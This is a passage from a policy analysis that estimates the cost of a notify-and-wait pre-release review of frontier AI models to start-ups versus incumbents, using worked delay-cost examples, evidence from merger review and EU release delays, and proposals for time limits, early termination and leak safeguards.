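A queue like EPA's would also do more damage in AI. The market for a chemical may change little during a year's wait. At METR's doubling time, the best models' time horizon would grow about tenfold in that year, and few customers would want the delayed model. But an AI regulator would probably receive dozens of filings a year, as EPA does for microorganisms, rather than the hundreds EPA receives for chemicals. It would have a better chance of keeping up, provided it had more than two people qualified to read them.

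## What notify-and-wait would cost entrants

Even if the regulator has enough staff to read every filing on time, developers still have to cover their expenses during the waiting period. An established company can do so with income from its older models, but an entrant releasing its first frontier model may have nothing else to sell.

### Four costs

Filing takes staff time and legal advice, and the developer must also pay a fee and fund any danger tests it would not otherwise have run. The initial wait then delays every developer that is ready to launch before it ends. A deep review adds a longer delay and the work of answering the regulator's questions. Investors and customers react to the possibility of a long review before anyone knows whether there will be one, so the uncertainty also hurts developers whose models clear on day 30.

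A simple formula gives the average, or expected, size of the first three costs:

expected delay = initial wait + (chance of a deep review × its length)

expected cost = (expected delay × daily loss) + filing cost + (chance of a deep review × cost of complying with it)

The daily loss is the hardest part to estimate. For an entrant with no product on sale, a rough measure is the cash it spends each day. That overstates the loss if its researchers can start on the next model while they wait, and understates it if the finished model loses value in the meantime. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was working for OpenAI by July 2026, believes this loss of value is large. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he argues that developers recoup much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink.

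If a new model is profitable for six months, a 30-day delay uses up about a sixth of that time. The company loses less when its competitors also have to wait, but a deep review delays only the company under review.

### An entrant with $300 million

Suppose an entrant has $300 million in cash and spends $40 million a month, or about $1.33 million a day. The initial wait is 30 days, and there is a 10% chance of a deep review lasting another 120 days. The expected delay is 30 + 0.1 × 120 = 42 days. If the whole wait delays the release, the entrant's expected spending during the delay is $56 million, about 19% of its cash.

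If the filing costs $400,000 and complying with a deep review costs $5 million, the other terms in the formula add only $0.9 million to the expected cost, and delay accounts for 98% of the total. If the entrant also had to spend $5 million on danger tests, delay would still account for about 90%.

The average wait of 42 days understates the risk to an individual entrant. Nine out of ten would wait 30 days and spend $40 million. The tenth would wait 150 days and spend $200 million, two thirds of its cash. It would then have 75 days to launch the model and find customers or new investors before its money ran out. An entrant may file only once, so it can't plan around the average the way a large company that files many times can.

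Investors would take the bad case into account. To be sure of surviving it, the entrant would need $144 million more than the expected $56 million. If investors valued the company at $1 billion before putting in the extra $144 million, they would receive 12.6% of it. The existing owners would give up that share for money the company would need only one time in ten.

Some investors might wait until the rules were clearer. ACT, the trade group for small technology firms, points out that AI development requires large investments that companies cannot undo, which makes waiting more attractive when policy is uncertain. Customers could hesitate too, because a business that needs a model in two months can't rely on one that may arrive in one month or in five.

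An incumbent can absorb the same delay much more easily. Suppose it spends $1.5 billion a month, earns $1.4 billion a month from older models and has $10 billion in cash. The table compares it with the entrant, and includes the case where the entrant files with 30 days of other work left, as in the earlier release calendar.

| | Expected delay | Expected cash used | Delay with a deep review | Cash used with a deep review |
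|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant, ready to launch when it files | 42 days | $56 million (19%) | 150 days | $200 million (67%) |
| Entrant, with 30 days of other work left | 12 days | $16 million (5%) | 120 days | $160 million (53%) |
| Incumbent, ready to launch when it files | 42 days | $140 million (1.4%) | 150 days | $500 million (5%) |

The incumbent also loses the extra income its new model would have earned. That loss could exceed the entrant's entire budget, but the incumbent is in no danger of closing. If the entrant does other work during the initial wait, it avoids most of its expected delay but only a fifth of the delay in the bad case.

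OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 shows how a wait affects an incumbent. For 13 days, only approved partners had the new model, but OpenAI could keep selling its earlier ones. Its competitors kept working during that time, and according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Meta and SpaceXAI, which were trying to catch up with the leaders, both released updated models in the week of OpenAI's public launch.

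### Does the rule protect incumbents?

Critics of AI regulation have long argued that it would protect the companies already at the frontier. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argued against licensing. He said newcomers would have to ask permission to build a model as good as the best existing one, and incumbents could gain influence over the board that decided. He also expected companies with full access to powerful models to use them to build better ones, so any lead would tend to grow.

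*Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column in The Alpena News, cites the Civil Aeronautics Board as a precedent. The board, which used to license US airlines, approved no new trunk carriers (major airlines flying the main routes) in 40 years.

A notify-and-wait rule avoids part of this problem because an entrant needs no permission and knows when the initial wait will end, but it can still be a barrier. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this point about the audits and pre-release evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint, which it says would act as a "tollbooth" just as a start-up tried to reach the frontier. OpenAI promises in the blueprint to avoid unnecessary barriers for start-ups, but the institute says this depends on where the threshold is and who pays.

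Suspicion has grown because the largest developers are asking for rules. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the proposals of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and notes opposition from competitors such as the Canadian developer Cohere. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) observes that big US developers are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models threaten their business.

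Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day in early December, according to VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that David Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that companies would use regulation for their own benefit.

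A company's motives are a reason to examine its proposal closely, but not evidence of whom it would hurt. Amodei's pause could set the leaders back most, because they probably gain the most from using their own newest models in research. A wait before release is more likely to favour incumbents, since they have older products to sell while they wait.

Supporters of regulation reply that very few companies would have to file. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers. Representative Scott Franklin says the FRONTIER Act covers only a "handful of companies", not start-ups (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Both describe the companies at the frontier today, but the objection concerns companies trying to join them.

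The FRONTIER Act's heavier duties apply only to a top tier of developers with both high revenue and high spending, so a company with no revenue is exempt from them however much it spends. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but calls this a loophole, because a research company could spend well over $10 billion before earning anything. He wants either high revenue or high spending to be enough to place a developer in the top tier.

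*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) also favours rules based on the developer rather than the model, and would cover only large developers. That approach would cost entrants little, but it would leave out dangerous models from small companies.

Another reply is that frontier training already costs far more than any filing, though this is relevant only to complaints about paperwork, not delay. ACT puts the cost of the main training run at between $4 million and more than $100 million, and cites Amodei's prediction that leading models would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. A $400,000 filing is less than 1% of the $56 million the start-up described earlier spent renting chips, but the expected delay in that example also costs $56 million.

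Licensing would usually cost an entrant more. Third Way, a think tank, proposes mandatory vetting of the most powerful models and would bar the public release of any that fail. If such a system developed a year-long queue like the one for new chemicals, the entrant in the example would run out of money after seven and a half months. Someone who expects licensing otherwise can reasonably see notify-and-wait as a good deal for entrants, though it would clearly cost them more than a reporting-only rule.

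Review could also help an unknown company by giving customers some reason to trust its model, but only if the regulator published what it had checked.

Delay is therefore a strong reason to think notify-and-wait would protect incumbents, while paperwork is a weak one. Most of the harm to entrants comes from long reviews and uncertain dates, and Congress can limit both without exempting anyone from the rule.

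### Evidence from mergers and from Europe

Companies that file under the HSR Act complain most about fixed costs. Hedger (2026), writing for the technology trade association NetChoice, says lawyers and trade groups thought the FTC's estimates of preparation time were too low, especially for first-time filers and smaller deals. He also objects that the expanded form required companies to search the files of whoever led the deal team, which was harder for small companies without specialist merger staff.

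This evidence comes from opponents of the form, and Hedger gives no figures by company size. The pattern is still plausible for AI, because an entrant would have to write its first filing from scratch, while an incumbent could adapt its last one. Merger thresholds also exempt the smallest deals, whereas an AI rule without an exemption for small companies would cover one as soon as its model crossed the compute threshold.

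ACT is concerned about delay. It says that when investors in venture-backed start-ups cash out, they do so through an acquisition more than 90% of the time. If merger review makes those sales slower or less certain, investors have less reason to fund new companies. ACT quotes a former FTC commissioner, who argued that "a barrier to exit is a barrier to entry". ACT's cases show how particular deals suffered, but not how many start-ups never found funding.

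A wait could hurt an AI entrant more than it hurts most merging companies, which can usually keep selling their existing products in the meantime. An entrant would also be more likely to face a deep review than a merger is to get a second request, which happens 2.4% of the time. But a merger can collapse when a contract deadline passes, as Verisk's did, while a developer with enough cash can still launch its model after a delay. Merger evidence therefore supports the claim that delay can be costly, but it can't be used to estimate the daily loss in the formula.

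GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* provides more direct evidence. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of these 68 cases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law.

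Delays were more common in the EU than in the UK, although their data protection laws are broadly similar. GovAI thinks this is probably because the EU enforced its law more strictly and took longer to explain how it applies to language models. Delays also became less common over time, perhaps because regulators had clarified the rules. This suggests that uncertainty about a rule, as well as the rule itself, can delay releases.

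GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had caused delays, but its data end before the main enforcement powers began in August 2026. The four companies it covers are also large incumbents that could launch in the United States while they dealt with European regulators. An American entrant waiting under a US rule might have no comparable market to sell to.

### Open-weight and foreign developers

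A developer that publishes its weights and sells no hosted access would face the highest certain cost. At a spending rate of $40 million a month, the 90-day wait proposed earlier would use $120 million, or 40% of the entrant's cash, even if the regulator found nothing wrong.

Open-weight models also help competition because other companies can build on them without depending on the original developer. In July 2026, nearly every large AI company except Anthropic signed a letter supporting open-source AI, according to BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*. Amodei did not sign but agreed that open-weight models expand access and strengthen competition. The long wait would therefore delay these benefits, and only the danger of an irreversible release can justify the delay.

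A developer could recover some of that cost by selling hosted access from day 30, through a cloud company if it had no suitable servers. But customers might pay little for access to a model they expected to download free two months later, so this would help some developers more than others.

Foreign developers are harder to reach. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model whose test results reportedly matched those of Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Dellinger 2026, *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun*). A US law could require a filing from any company that offered such a model to American customers, including a cloud company that had no part in building it. But the law could not stop Moonshot from posting the weights in China, or easily stop people elsewhere from downloading them, so it would delay legitimate American customers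 more than it would delay criminals.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* that Sacks used Kimi K3 to warn against US regulation. The model's success is poor evidence against a notify-and-wait rule, because no US statute required a wait when Moonshot caught up. But it does show that customers could go elsewhere if American entrants had to wait. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes growing use of Chinese open-weight models abroad.

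Governments can also create uncertainty deliberately. Ball predicted that the Trump administration would eventually create regulatory risk around the use of Chinese open-weight models so that most American companies would avoid them without a ban. He later said that this was a forecast, not advice, according to IT之家's *OpenAI高管批Kimi K3开源，硅谷多方驳斥其观点* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. Sacks said it was completely unacceptable to use uncertainty as a weapon. A domestic entrant would be just as vulnerable if officials could hint at a deep review without opening one.

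American developers face the same problem when they sell abroad. *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, had spent years planning in case foreign governments suddenly cut off access to frontier models. The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos showed that the risk was real. Foreign customers who fear another cutoff have a reason to choose a local supplier, so uncertainty about US rules can hurt American entrants and help foreign ones.

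### Rivals and leaks

A competitor would gain from persuading the regulator to open a deep review. Suppose the competitor earns an extra $1 million for each day the entrant stays off the market. If lobbying raises the chance of a 120-day review from 10% to 20%, the competitor's expected gain is $12 million. The entrant's expected delay rises from 42 days to 54, which costs it another $16 million.

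The regulator should hear from rivals, because they employ many of the people best able to spot a dangerous flaw. Amazon develops its own models, and its researchers found a real way around Fable's safeguards. The regulator should require a rival to submit a test that others can repeat, and a complaint that a model is "too powerful" should not be grounds for review without one. Unless the danger is urgent, the regulator should show the entrant the evidence before acting on it. After the review, it could publish the names of the companies that requested it.

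Filing creates a risk that rivals will learn about an unreleased model and lobby against it. A leaked launch date would also give an incumbent time to cut prices, bring forward its own release or sign customers to long contracts. Leaked technical details could be even more useful to rivals. Leaks would usually hurt an entrant more than an incumbent, because people already expect new models from OpenAI and Google, while a new company may depend on surprise.

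Exempting filings from freedom-of-information requests, as the HSR Act does, would not prevent every leak. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that a government evaluator would have to hire people from frontier developers, because few others have the expertise, and that some would probably return to the industry. It adds that OpenAI's plan mentions no safeguards for this, such as barring officials from cases involving a former employer or making them wait before taking a job with a developer. An AI law should include both of these safeguards, require a record of everyone who opens a filing, and bar outside evaluators from testing an entrant's model while they work on a close competitor's.

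Unlike the filings, the review rules should be public, because secrecy favours the companies that officials consult, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued.

### Reducing the cost

Shortening the wait helps an entrant far more than simplifying the form, because delay accounts for nearly all the expected cost. The table shows how possible changes would affect the same entrant, which had an expected delay of 42 days and could lose $200 million in the bad case. In the table, early termination means that three quarters of the filings that avoid a deep review clear on day 15.

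| Change | Expected delay | Expected cash used | Cash used with a deep review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early termination | 32 days | $43 million (14%) | $200 million (67%) |
| Deep review limited to 60 days | 36 days | $48 million (16%) | $120 million (40%) |
| Both | 26 days | $35 million (12%) | $120 million (40%) |
| 60-day limit, with 30 days of other work left at filing | 6 days | $8 million (3%) | $80 million (27%) |

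Early termination shortens the average delay more, but the fixed limit is more valuable to a company that might run out of money. The limit also lets the regulator review more models in depth. If the chance of a deep review rose to 25% but none lasted more than 60 days, the expected delay would be 45 days, close to the original 42, and the longest wait would fall from 150 days to 90.

Early termination would suit many entrants because their first frontier models will often be no more capable than models the regulator has already examined. Hedger suggests a similar shortcut for mergers, modelled on reforms the European Commission adopted in 2023. Companies with plainly harmless deals would send a short form, and the agencies could still ask for the full one. An AI developer could use a short form if standard tests showed that its model was no more dangerous than one already reviewed, and if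 its safeguards were at least as strong. A developer that publishes its model's weights should not qualify if the earlier model was only hosted.

A time limit helps entrants only if the regulator keeps to it. The single 15-day extension proposed earlier for an overloaded office would cost this entrant another $20 million. If the regulator extended a fifth of all filings, extensions would add an average of $4 million per filing, and entrants would be paying for the government's staff shortage. If the regulator had to choose which filings to extend, it could start with those of incumbents, unless the entrant's model looked more dangerous.

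Lower fees would help entrants only a little. If ten of the 60 filers in the earlier example were entrants and paid $50,000 instead of the average $250,000, the other 50 would have to pay $290,000 each to keep total fee income the same. Each entrant would save $200,000, which is less than the cost of four hours of delay at $1.33 million a day. Some of the fee income might help more if it paid for outside testers for entrants that have none of their own.

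Advice before filing could save much more. An entrant could ask the regulator whether its planned tests were adequate or whether a change to its model required a new filing, and get a written answer within ten working days. If that advice cut the entrant's chance of a 120-day review from 10% to 5%, it would save six days of expected delay, worth $8 million.

The regulator should treat its answer as binding unless the facts change or new evidence of danger appears, and should publish a version without the company's name so others can use it. Asking must remain optional, because otherwise officials could keep a developer in talks for months before accepting its filing, and the 30-day limit would start too late to protect the developer from delay.
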